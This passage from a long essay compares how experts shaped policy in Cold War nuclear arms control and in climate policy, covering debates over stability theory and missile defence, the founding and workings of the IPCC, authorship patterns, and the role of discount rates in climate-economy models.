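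Gallagher, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, thinks later experts neglected this half of the work because of their backgrounds. Most were physicists, engineers, systems analysts or economists who trusted technical analysis more than the softer social sciences, and people with similar leanings were then more likely to enter the field and do well in it. They also based their claim to know better than the generals on their ability to reduce a murky problem to a few assumptions and strict logic. Hedley Bull, whose 1961 book raised awkward political questions, became obscure in the United States, and Gallagher says few arms control experts know much about him today. This is about the most direct case anyone has made for founder influence in this field, but it is an insider's observation, and she gives no figures on who entered or left.

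### From Cambridge to Moscow

Adler gave the founders an even larger role. In *The emergence of cooperation*, he argued that an American epistemic community devised the theory of arms control, that the government chose its ideas as the basis for negotiation, and that the experts then passed them to their Soviet counterparts, which led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. He saw the community as a coalition whose factions disagreed about a good deal but united against both campaigners for full disarmament and those who believed a nuclear war could be won. Most senior military officers found the theory of arms control odd because it implied that American forces should perhaps not target Soviet missiles and that American cities might be better left undefended.

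Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, adopted much of the founders' thinking. In March 1969 Schelling told a House subcommittee that concern about the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion for choosing weapons and for designing an agreement with Moscow.

Soviet scientists encountered the ideas at conferences. In early 1964 the physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann gave a paper on missile defence and the arms race to a Pugwash meeting at Udaipur in India, and from 1965 a Soviet-American study group led by Doty met for ten years. Persuasion was slow. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was unmoved when McNamara argued against missile defences at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Five years later the two governments signed a treaty that allowed each two defended sites, and in 1974 they cut that to one.

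The argument is weakest on the Soviet side. Adler relied on memoirs, Western studies of Soviet doctrine and some conversations, and he listed other reasons for Moscow to sign. The Americans were ahead in technology, missiles with multiple warheads were coming, and Soviet leaders wanted parity, better relations with the West and money for the civilian economy. One analyst he cited dated the change in Soviet doctrine to the end of 1966 and another to 1964 and 1965, so Doty's group had little time to cause it. There is also a domestic American explanation. According to *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, an obituary in Peace Magazine, President Nixon had to negotiate because Americans did not want nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs.

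Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, which Doty had founded, paid for part of Adler's research, and Schelling commented on the text. Adler therefore probably gave the founders' view of their own influence a sympathetic hearing, though that does not make the argument wrong.

### Wilson's counter-history

Wilson's *Strange Stability* (2025) begins with who employed the experts. Wilson treats stability as a flexible metaphor, taken from physics, economics and cybernetics, that could justify a wide range of policies. Many of the people who used it, whom he calls "R&D elites", worked for the Pentagon or weapons contractors. Whatever else they recommended, they supported constant military research and a steadily modernised arsenal.

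In his interview with the Harvard Gazette, he argued that American strategists did not deduce the policy from the theory, because they talked about protecting retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability. This is fair as an account of Wohlstetter, whose bomber studies came years before Schelling's paper. It is a weaker argument against the theory, since a theory developed after the practice could still explain why the practice was sensible.

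Wilson also holds that the experts used the idea of stability to push disarmament aside. They said that nobody could verify disarmament, and that in a world without the bomb the first side to rearm would have a great advantage. Ten secret missiles would be decisive against a rival with none but would hardly matter against a rival with 100. This reasoning is sound, if incomplete, and Wilson mainly replies that it was very convenient for the military research organisations the experts represented.

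His most disputed example is a March 1968 *Scientific American* article by Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb. The Johnson administration had recently announced Sentinel, a light missile defence with 15 sites in the continental United States and one each in Hawaii and Alaska. Bethe and Garwin explained to general readers how an attacker could get past such a system with decoys and other cheap devices, and they became famous as opponents of missile defence.

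*Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), an admiring essay on the book, retells Wilson's version of how this happened. In his account, Bethe and Garwin submitted a draft supporting the weapon, and the magazine's staff steered them into opposing it, while both continued to profit from contracts with weapons makers. Wilson calls the wider pattern the "doctrine of development without deployment", in which experts opposed building a system but favoured funding research on it.

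### The replies

Wilson set out the case against the two physicists in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2026. By April the magazine had printed four replies, according to its *Hans Bethe* index page. Garwin's son Tom wrote one, the physicist Frank von Hippel, who had worked with both of the accused, wrote another, and Herbert Lin wrote a third.

The fourth, *Responsibility in scholarship* by the nuclear historian Barton Bernstein (2026), compares Wilson's account with the documents. Eisenhower's science advisers wrote in 1960 that there "may be" valid arguments about the Nike-Zeus missile defence, and Bernstein points out that Wilson turned this into a firm statement that there were. Wilson also quoted an 18-page report of 1965 by a presidential panel without mentioning the panel's warning, early in the text, that deployment might leave the United States worse off in the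 long run. Bernstein asks for evidence that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after 1952, and believes there is none.

Bernstein's best evidence is a letter that Garwin sent to every senator in July 1969, attacking Safeguard, Nixon's successor to Sentinel. In it Garwin said he had helped develop the concepts behind the system, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to hide his weapons work. The letter is weaker evidence in Bethe's defence. Bernstein does not dispute that Bethe had financial ties to defence contractors, and objects only to the assumption that they shaped his opinions. The story of the draft depends on Bethe's papers, which the government has since closed to researchers on national-security grounds, so other historians cannot check it against them. Bernstein wants Wilson to put his copies online.

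Bernstein ends up close to Wilson on one point. He notes that the magazine advertised the article as nullifying any missile defence yet proposed, whereas Bethe and Garwin wrote of reducing a system's effectiveness, which left them room to support a light one. If so, the two men never opposed missile defence as such, and the editors helped the public misread them. Their position would also have been consistent with stability theory, under which defending silos is acceptable.

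The public had reason to want critics with inside knowledge. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, includes a chapter on how officials publicly misrepresented the confidential advice they had received about Sentinel and Safeguard. Only someone who knew the advice could contradict them. Matias reports that Commander Michael Axel, reviewing Wilson's book for the US Naval Institute, made the related point that policymakers lean on experts' forecasts because nations so rarely use nuclear weapons that there is little experience to draw from.

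Much of Adler's account holds even if Wilson is right about the money. In that account, officials select among ideas, and an idea that preserved deterrence, spared the missile programmes and kept the laboratories busy was easy to select. The ABM Treaty fits both accounts because it stopped nearly all deployment but let research continue.

Wilson's claim that these experts "always" argued for more weapons research is harder to accept. Wiesner, Killian and their colleagues worked for years, against the AEC's opposition, for a ban on nuclear tests, which would have directly hampered weapons research. Many of the scientists had asked for a broader ban than the treaty Kennedy got in 1963, which only moved testing underground. The number of tests then rose, so the laboratories lost little.

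Other readers doubt that either story identifies the main cause of events. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Strange Stability* (2026), a summary of a review in *Foreign Affairs*, the scientists helped policymakers organise their thoughts but had less effect on nuclear decisions than people commonly believe. The historian Gavin returns to Schelling in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026). On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), he said that people often invoke strategic stability without defining it, and that Cold War politics drove the American nuclear posture. Mutual vulnerability was also hard to reconcile with Washington's promises to its allies, because a president who accepts that Soviet missiles can destroy New York is less believable when he offers to fight a nuclear war for Bonn.

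### Who paid for the second generation

The treaty of 1972 did not improve the field's standing in government. Critics led by Senator Henry Jackson complained that the negotiators had conceded too much, and in 1973 Nixon cut the budget of ACDA, the field's main employer, and replaced many of its senior people. That year he also abolished PSAC, where service had been the field's best credential, after several of its members and consultants had publicly opposed his programmes.

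By then the founders were setting up other places to work. During the 1970s the Ford Foundation paid for centres of arms control and international security at several universities, including Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Cornell. Doty ran the Harvard centre, where the journal *International Security* began in 1976. In his thesis, Wilson says the arms controllers created the centres themselves, with foundation money.

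The centres created a regular career path where earlier careers had been improvised. A student could now write a doctorate on nuclear strategy, hold a fellowship at one of the centres, publish in the journal and become known to the people who filled posts in Washington. This path gradually replaced wartime laboratory service as proof of competence. It also changed the field's membership, since most of the new doctoral students were political scientists. The system was open enough to train Wilson, one of its critics, who held a predoctoral fellowship at CISAC in 2013–14 while writing his thesis and presented his work at a seminar for nuclear security fellows of the Stanton Foundation, one of the later funders.

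Funding grew in the 1980s, when President Reagan's arms build-up and his planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, alarmed much of the public. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation became major funders, and MacArthur paid for peace and security fellowships that the Social Science Research Council awarded to doctoral students and recent graduates.

Some of the new leaders had the founders' training but other priorities. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, became chairman of the Federation of American Scientists in 1979. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, he joined the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals and concentrated on ending nuclear tests and the production of fissile materials, the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs need. Both aims would directly restrict the development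 and production of weapons, and neither depends on calculations about who strikes first. Three physicists give a first-hand account of such efforts in the 1980s and 1990s in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, which Physics Today published in 2026. An accompanying photograph shows the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov in Kazakhstan in 1986 with Thomas Cochran, whose American team set up seismometers near the Soviet test site to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban.

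Training in physics evidently did not commit anyone to stability. Von Hippel's group worked at a university with foundation support, whereas many of the founders had consulted for the Pentagon and its contractors. If Wilson is right about employers, we would expect that difference to matter, though people who disliked weapons work may also have chosen their funders accordingly.

The centres had their clearest success as the Cold War ended. In 1991 a group at Harvard that included the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defence secretary, studied what might happen to the Soviet arsenal if the Soviet Union broke up. Their work helped Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar win funding to secure and dismantle the weapons.

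### Losing the word, the agency and the patrons

Reagan's officials had meanwhile kept the founders' central term, stability, but changed its meaning. According to Gallagher, they believed that Soviet leaders had a doctrine for fighting a nuclear war, and concluded that the United States needed superior forces to deter them. If an exchange left the Soviet Union with 50 missiles and the United States with 17, they would have seen a defeat, whereas Schelling would have counted the 170 surviving warheads. Late in 1985, as the historian James Cameron recounts, Schelling complained in *Foreign Affairs* that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s.

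In the 1990s officials worried more about proliferation and terrorism than about a Russian attack. Gallagher notes that many former champions of treaties came to prefer practical projects and voluntary exchanges of information, which produced results faster and did not need the Senate's consent. On 1 April 1999 the government closed ACDA and moved its functions into the State Department, a merger that Senator Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had pressed for. Forty years earlier, Humphrey had found no staff or funds for arms control studies in that department. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

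Private funders then withdrew too. The Hewlett Foundation ended its nuclear programme in the mid-2010s, after several years. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private backers of nuclear policy work, wound down its grants by 2023. The field had few other funders of that size.

The Scoville Fellowship, named after the former head of ACDA's science bureau, still places a small number of recent graduates with policy organisations in Washington. Its *Articles by Scoville Fellows in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lists a 2024 fellow at the Stimson Center, a think tank, who co-wrote an article on nuclear weapons the following February. It also lists a 2022 fellow who wrote in early 2026 about how governments hide intelligence on climate change.

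New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States had to move beyond concepts designed for a world of two nuclear powers. He said any new agreement would have to cover all Russian weapons and China's growing arsenal. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026), he objected less to arms control itself than to agreements that bind one side more than the other, and he still spoke of strategic stability.

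Opponents of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump has proposed, make the same two objections that Bethe and Garwin made to Sentinel in 1968. In October 2026, Lamb and Grego argued in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the shield would not work at any affordable price. Three weeks later, they argued in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that it would increase the danger of war.

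## Climate, 1970s to 1992: scientists already employed, policy offices still missing

Climate policy started with far more paid experts than arms control did. The atomic scientists had worked on arms control in their spare time or as consultants. In the 1970s, scientists could study the climate as part of their ordinary jobs because governments had long paid for weather forecasting. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* describes how military money after 1945 helped turn forecasting from drawing maps by hand into a branch of computing. Researchers later developed the forecasting programs into models of the whole climate. The national weather services also cooperated through a United Nations agency, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), so their staff already knew colleagues abroad.

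Hardly anyone had a job turning this research into policy. In 1979 the Climate Research Board, which oversaw climate studies for the US National Academy of Sciences, had official contacts in ten federal departments and agencies, from Agriculture to Defense. All ten had some interest in the climate, but none was responsible for deciding what to do about carbon dioxide.

### Five days at Woods Hole

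Several American studies in the late 1970s concluded that burning coal, oil and gas would warm the planet. One came from JASON, a group of academic scientists, mostly physicists, who spent their summers advising the Pentagon. The White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the studies were sound, and the Academy brought nine scientists to Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July 1979. Jule Charney, an MIT meteorologist who had helped make the first computer weather forecasts, chaired the group. Six of the nine worked at universities, two at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado and one at an oceanographic institution.

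The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) examined only how well anyone could predict the effect on the climate if carbon dioxide were certain to rise on a known schedule. The nine physical scientists in the study group did not try to forecast how much fuel people would burn, because they did not think themselves competent to predict human society. This left a physics problem that they could tackle in a week.

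They compared existing results from the models of two federal research groups, Syukuro Manabe's in Princeton and James Hansen's in New York, and checked them against simpler calculations of the planet's heat balance. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about four extra watts of heat per square metre. If nothing else changed, the surface would warm by roughly 1.2°C before it gave off enough heat to restore the balance. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight.

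The arithmetic is the same as in Schelling's model of fear between two nuclear powers. If each degree of warming leads to another 0.6 of a degree, the total is 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 3°C. If each degree adds only 0.2, the total is 1.5°C, and if it adds about 0.73, the total is 4.5°C. Moderate doubt about the feedbacks, especially clouds, therefore produces a wide range of answers. The more realistic models gave between 2 and 3.5°C. Charney's group judged 3°C most likely, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way, which gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Scientists did not narrow that range much until 2021.

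Charney's group also noted that the oceans would absorb heat and delay the warming. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board, concluded in his foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." But nobody had asked the group for policy recommendations, and it made none.

### Villach, 1985

Another Academy committee did consider policy, and in 1983 it advised against quick action on fossil fuels. Schelling, a member, explained in its report that carbon dioxide was the main focus because Congress had authorised the study in a law about carbon-intensive fuels and the Department of Energy managed the research. The committee doubted that governments could agree on controls. It could think of few successful environmental agreements among many nations, the most prominent being the nuclear test ban.

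Two years later, 89 scientists from 29 countries met at Villach in Austria and reached a very different conclusion. They told governments that policies on energy and fossil fuels could greatly affect future warming, and asked for preparations for a possible global convention. The WMO, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation, had invited them.

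New science does not explain the change. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the Villach findings with earlier assessments and found hardly any difference. Villach gave the same range for warming as the Charney report. A background study directed by the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin in Stockholm gave a higher upper limit, 5.5°C, and a somewhat later date for the doubling of carbon dioxide than previous reports.

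Franz found several other reasons. Participants paid much more attention to methane, chlorofluorocarbons and other gases, which could bring the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide forward to about 2030. The Academy's committee had discussed these gases in 1983, but the news startled many people at Villach, who were biologists, engineers or government scientists from other fields. An Alberta official had already asked James Bruce, the Canadian official who chaired the meeting, whether bailing out drought-stricken farms was a waste of money. Participants also attended as individuals, and the organisers asked them to set aside their national policies.

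Governments signed a convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, so a treaty about the atmosphere no longer seemed unrealistic. Thomas Malone, an American meteorologist who had urged "caution not panic" before Congress in 1984, announced at the Villach conference that he had changed his mind.

The sponsors' interests cannot fully explain why the Department of Energy's committee preferred caution and the UN agencies' later conference preferred a treaty, because the ozone agreement came between the two.

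### Six advisers and the institutes behind them

The three sponsors of Villach set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986, and each supplied two of its six members. Bolin, a member, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle" (Agrawala 1997, *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*). The group had no formal duty to report to governments, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. An observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

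Gordon Goodman, another member, found money elsewhere by persuading the Rockefeller Brothers Fund to pay for two workshops in the autumn of 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. He directed the Beijer Institute, a small environmental research centre in Stockholm, and organised the workshops with Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and George Woodwell of the Woods Hole Research Center. Organisations like these employed the first people who worked on climate policy as well as climate science.

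The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), the oldest of them with an international staff, opened in 1972 at Laxenburg, near Vienna, so that scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries could work on shared problems. Systems analysis, the use of mathematical models to compare policies, had developed largely at RAND, and IIASA's second director, Roger Levien, came from there. In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus wrote a paper at IIASA on whether the world could control carbon dioxide.

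The World Resources Institute opened in Washington in 1982 with money from the MacArthur Foundation. Its founder, Gustave Speth, had chaired President Carter's Council on Environmental Quality and lost his post when Carter lost the election. The institute helped pay for the Stockholm study that the Villach conference relied on.

Jill Jäger had perhaps the clearest career as a climate policy specialist. She took part in the 1985 assessment, edited the accounts of the Villach and Bellagio meetings, and wrote the background paper for a much larger conference in Toronto in June 1988. By 1997 she was IIASA's deputy director. Climate policy also had a link to arms control, since Agrawala and Franz both wrote their studies for a project at Doty's Harvard centre.

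Participants at Bellagio proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, based mainly on how fast tree species can migrate. Meeting that limit might require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by as much as two-thirds. At Toronto, 341 delegates from 46 countries called for a 20 per cent cut by 2005, a target Agrawala traces to a small group of energy experts. He objects that the evidence could not support a single safe rate of warming for every ecosystem and society, and that deciding how much risk people should tolerate is a value judgement that scientists have no special qualification to make.

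### Why governments wanted their own panel

In June 1987, the WMO's executive council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change, several months before the Bellagio workshop and a year before the Toronto conference. Agrawala shows that these dates do not fit Oppenheimer's later account, in which Bellagio shaped Toronto and Toronto gave impetus to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

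The main pressure came from Washington. After Villach, UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action. American agencies could not agree on a reply:

- The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The department had been working on its own assessment, and its staff had tried without much success to promote it at Villach.
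- The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and any action expensive.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention, but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first.

An intergovernmental assessment gave each of them something. It would use official experts, take time, and might make a treaty easier later. It also kept Tolba from controlling the subject as he had controlled the ozone negotiations. Skodvin adds that the United States probably wanted a firm hold on any discussion of emission cuts.

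Other governments had better reasons than delay. Most of the scientists at Villach came from rich countries, and Bolin told a sceptical colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own people had played no part. A treaty would affect energy use everywhere, so the experts needed the trust of governments as well as a good reputation among other experts.

| Group | Who chose the members | Who had to agree to the text |
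|---|---|---|
| Charney's group, 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | The group, after review by other scientists |
| Villach conference, 1985 | WMO, UNEP and ICSU | The participants |
| Advisory Group, 1986 | WMO, UNEP and ICSU, two members each | The members |
| IPCC, from 1988 | The panel's officers, mostly from nominations by governments and other organisations | Governments, line by line for the summaries |

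A US government study of high-flying aircraft influenced the new panel's design. N. Sundararaman, an American scientist on loan to the WMO, had begun his career on the study, which covered the science, the effects and the possible responses together. He thought the panel should do the same, and helped draft the 1987 resolution. When the panel first met in November 1988, with Bolin as chairman, it set up three working groups. Britain led the one on science, the Soviet Union the one on effects, and the United States the one on responses.

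### From the first report to the convention

Governments met at Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990 to approve the first report. A British diplomat remembered the meeting ending at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates crowded on the podium shouting at each other. The summary of the science nevertheless stated plainly that if emissions continued as usual, the climate would warm faster in the next century than in any period of the past 10,000 years. By most accounts, this summary did a great deal to start serious negotiations. The summaries on impacts and responses had much less effect because the experts on those subjects agreed less.

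Diplomats and lawyers dominated the American-led group on responses, which had meanwhile been discussing what a convention might contain. Skodvin suggests that this protected the scientists, because the political arguments could take place there instead. Brazil and Mexico distrusted a panel in which developing countries played such a small part, and they saw climate as a development issue. They pressed the UN General Assembly to take over, and it created a separate negotiating committee in 1990.

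In June 1992, at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. IIED's *The critical role of science in guiding UN climate negotiations* quotes its aim of keeping greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The convention did not define "dangerous", which left open the question the Bellagio group had tried to answer with a number. It also created a permanent secretariat, one of the first institutions to employ people in climate policy.

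Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations, told Agrawala that there would "definitely not" have been a convention without the IPCC. Neither man was neutral, since Ripert had chaired one of the panel's committees and Agrawala had worked for the panel. But Ripert gave a specific reason: attending the panel had taught government officials about the problem. The number of countries attending from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew from 14 at the first session to 48 in 1990. Each of these countries needed at least one official at home who knew something about climate change, so the panel created some of the demand for its own expertise.

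### Line by line

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its authors write chapters that other experts and governments review. Governments then "accept" the chapters as a whole, but they approve the short summary for policymakers word by word, under a rule the panel formalized in 1993.

De Pryck, who observed the panel's sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes in *Governmental Approval* how delegates and authors agree on the wording of a draft. The authors sit on a podium while delegates go through the draft and propose changes, and they judge whether each new wording still fits the underlying chapters. When a few delegates object, they may talk with the authors at the back of the hall. Larger disputes go to a separate room under two government chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. If nobody can find an acceptable wording, the panel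 can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

A government finds it awkward to dispute a text in treaty talks after its own delegates have approved it. This gives the experts an advantage that no earlier group of climate scientists had, but it has limits. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, and had the panel record that this did not mean it endorsed the findings.

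Governments mostly influence the summary, which is the part that politicians read. De Pryck's account makes it hard to believe John Houghton, who had led the science group and insisted that nobody had ever changed a summary for political reasons. In 2014 several governments objected to a graph of emissions by countries' income and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 emissions treaty, had worked, both of which touched on negotiations then under way. Some authors complained that they had ended up with a summary by policymakers rather than for them. But authors have some power too. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice that year, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates found a compromise.

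Agrawala thought the bargain was worth making because the panel's cautious sentences were easier to defend than Bellagio's targets. But he suggested that a large majority should be enough to approve a summary, so that one or two countries could not hold up the rest. The panel still works by consensus, and according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when to publish the seventh report.

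*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), from the campaigning Third World Network, reports that some governments want all three volumes in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others say this would rush the authors and politicise the science. At an online session in early December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The authors have been working since 2025 without an agreed deadline.

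### Unpaid authors

The IPCC decides who counts as a leading climate expert, but it pays hardly any of them. In 1997 it had fewer than eight professional staff. Volunteer scientists write its reports while their universities and laboratories keep paying their salaries. Agrawala saw an advantage in this, because people without permanent posts at the panel have less reason to defend the way it works. But authors need an employer willing to spare them, and such employers are harder to find in poor countries. In 1989 the panel spent about $254,000 on travel to its meetings for 80 experts from developing countries. A Cuban author told Agrawala that the work had helped train more than 50 scientists in Cuba, though he thought this was possible only because Cuba already had well-educated people.

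Lead authors of IPCC reports need a nomination. In Britain, according to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC*, experts apply to an official in the energy department, who decides whether to nominate them. Observer organisations and members of the Bureau, the panel's elected officers, can also nominate people, and the Bureau makes the final choice. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* notes that a government that nominates a scientist does not necessarily share the scientist's views or expect the scientist to represent the government's.

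Competition for places on IPCC reports has grown. The IPCC (2024) reports that the Bureau chose 743 authors and review editors from about 2,827 nominations for the sixth report, or 26 per cent. For the seventh it chose 664 from 3,771, or 18 per cent. Younger researchers can take part without a nomination as chapter scientists, who give the author teams technical and logistical help.

Institutions value IPCC authorship. The Potsdam Institute published *Seventh Assessment Report of the IPCC has nine Lead Authors* (2025) three days after the panel announced its choices. It is harder to establish how much authorship helps a scientist's career, because the IPCC Bureau picks people with strong publication records, who might well have won good posts anyway. Unlike a security clearance, authorship leaves people free to discuss publicly everything they have assessed, and no government can revoke it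 afterwards.

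## Climate since 1992: which disciplines set the questions

Researchers measuring the influence of arms control's founders have to rely on letters, memoirs and consulting contracts. Climate policy has better records. Every IPCC report names its authors and lists the research they cited, so readers can count the disciplines both come from. Most of the field's founders were meteorologists and physicists, and a smaller group were economists and systems analysts who studied energy at places like IIASA. If founders shape priorities, the disciplines of both groups should still show up in the reports decades later, even after others have joined.

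### What the reports cite

In 2011, Bjurström and Polk published an early count of disciplines, based on the journals cited in the IPCC's third assessment report of 2001. Petersen (2022), in *Disciplines*, reports that they found the natural sciences dominant, above all the earth sciences. Other writers added that economics received most of the attention given to social science. Petersen, who has sat on the IPCC as a Dutch government delegate, describes a ranking with physical science first, biology, engineering and economics in the middle, and the humanities and interview-based social science last.

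These counts had no baseline. A report that takes two-thirds of its citations from natural science is biased towards it only if natural science makes up less than two-thirds of the research on climate change. *A topography of climate change research* (Callaghan, Minx and Forster, 2020) made this comparison by matching more than 400,000 publications from Web of Science, a large index of academic journals, to the IPCC's reference lists. It divided each discipline's share of the IPCC's citations by its share of the whole literature, so that a score of 1 means proportional treatment. The social sciences scored below 1 in the third assessment. By the fifth, published in 2013 and 2014, they scored 1.32, the highest of any discipline, and political science scored higher than economics. The underrepresented subjects were agricultural science and engineering. Papers on buildings, for instance, made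 up a share of the literature 3.34 times as large as their share of the IPCC's citations.

This is good evidence against the charge that IPCC authors ignore social scientists, but weaker evidence against founder influence. Social science journals publish only about a tenth of climate papers, so a score of 1.32 still leaves them a small minority. The index also misses some books and most official reports. And the panel helped shape the literature. Petersen notes that in the 1990s the panel's needs helped steer research money towards reducing uncertainty in physical science, with much less for questions about people. So even a report that reflected the literature in exact proportion would reproduce the founders' priorities. Callaghan and colleagues come close to this point when they attribute any shortage of social science in the reports to researchers producing, or funders paying for, too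 little of it.

They also found that IPCC reports once cited the equivalent of 60 per cent of the climate literature and now cite about 20 per cent. IPCC authors now have to leave out far more, so it matters more who they are.

### Two tools from the 1970s

Nordhaus, a Yale economist, came to climate change by accident during a year at IIASA. In an interview with IIASA (2019), he recalled that he shared an office with a climatologist, Allan Murphy, who asked whether he knew about climate change, and that he knew a little. He had been building models of energy use, and he added greenhouse gases and the carbon cycle to one of them. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (Nordhaus, 1975), he used it to look for the cheapest mix of fuels that would keep carbon dioxide below a given limit.

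Nordhaus did not yet have a way to choose the limit. In *Thinking About Carbon Dioxide* (1980), he observed that almost all the scientific work had gone into the carbon cycle and the climate. A few papers dealt with the economic effects and the cost of cutting emissions, but nobody had weighed the effects against the cost.

He later weighed the costs and benefits himself with a model called DICE, the best known of the integrated assessment models, which join an economy to a simple climate. In DICE, producing goods emits carbon dioxide, which accumulates and warms the planet, and the warming destroys some of what people produce. They can avoid part of the loss by spending money on cutting emissions. The model searches for the path with the greatest total welfare over time, and the result is a carbon price equal to the damage that one more tonne would do. Fiddaman, a modeller of a different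 school, criticised DICE in *Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/Economy Model* (1995), noting that it supported only limited cuts and objecting that it took population growth and progress in cleaner technology as given.

Much of that advice depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists mark down a cost or benefit for each year of delay. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today will do $1,000 of damage in a hundred years. At 1 per cent a year, preventing that damage is worth $370 today. At 3 per cent it is worth $52, and at 5 per cent less than $8. Now suppose a government can choose among three ways of cutting emissions, with these invented costs:

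| Cut | Cost per tonne today | Worth it at 1%? | At 3%? | At 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulate houses | $5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace coal power stations | $40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rebuild steelworks | $200 | Yes | No | No |

The three columns use the same climate science but differ partly in a moral judgement. If incomes grow by 1 per cent a year, and a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, a discount rate of 1 per cent follows from our descendants being better off. Raising it to 3 per cent on grounds of impatience means counting a person alive in a century about a seventh as much as a person alive now.

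Defenders of higher rates argue that if other investments return 5 per cent, the $40 that would have replaced coal power could grow to about $5,260 in a century, five times the damage. This is a good argument if somebody actually invests the $40 for a hundred years and gives the proceeds to the people who suffer the damage. Economists argued publicly about the rate after 2006, when Nicholas Stern, reporting to the British government, used about 1.4 per cent and recommended deep cuts at once. Nordhaus thought that rate far too low. Vecchione, in *Deliberating beyond evidence*, ties the choice of rate to fairness between generations, which evidence alone cannot settle. Philosophers work on such questions, but none was an IPCC author until the fifth assessment.

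Researchers at IIASA and elsewhere also took up Nordhaus's 1975 question of how to meet a limit most cheaply. Their larger models represent power stations, vehicles and land in some detail, and calculate the cheapest path to a temperature limit that somebody else has chosen. This avoids the argument about how much a ruined harvest is worth, but the results still depend on discounting. At 5 per cent, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air in fifty years' time for $200 counts as $17 today, so the model selects it over replacing a coal plant now for $40 a tonne.

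The IPCC's projections since the fifth assessment have relied heavily on one such removal method, in which people grow crops or trees, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide. Petersen argues that this is partly because the models largely leave out food supplies, human rights and the politics of turning so much land into plantations.

### Forty-four authors

The modellers worked within the IPCC's third working group, which covers cutting emissions. In the early 1990s IIASA held workshops that called for integrated assessment, and the panel then included the subject in that group's work. Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, collected the CVs of the group's authors for the fifth assessment and mapped their co-authorship network. More of them had trained at universities in the United States and Britain than in any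 other country, including many who represented other countries. A small number of people connected most of the network.

Two of the same researchers, Hughes and Paterson, then counted how often the report cited its own 279 authors (*Narrowing the climate field*, 2017). They found that 38 people received 53 per cent of those citations and 71 received none. The report cited no work by 49 per cent of its authors from poorer countries, compared with 12 per cent of those from richer ones. Hughes and Paterson combined the most cited authors with the best-connected co-authors to identify a core of 44 people, of whom 39 were men and 27 were European. Economics was the largest discipline in this core, with 17 people.

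| | The core of 44 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New to the IPCC | 32% | 73% of all authors of the fifth assessment |
| Had worked at IIASA, or written with someone who had | 77% | 36% of authors in the working group |
| Published research to fill gaps found while writing the report | 67% | 46% of other authors surveyed |
| Already preparing research for the next report | 92% | 46% of all authors surveyed |

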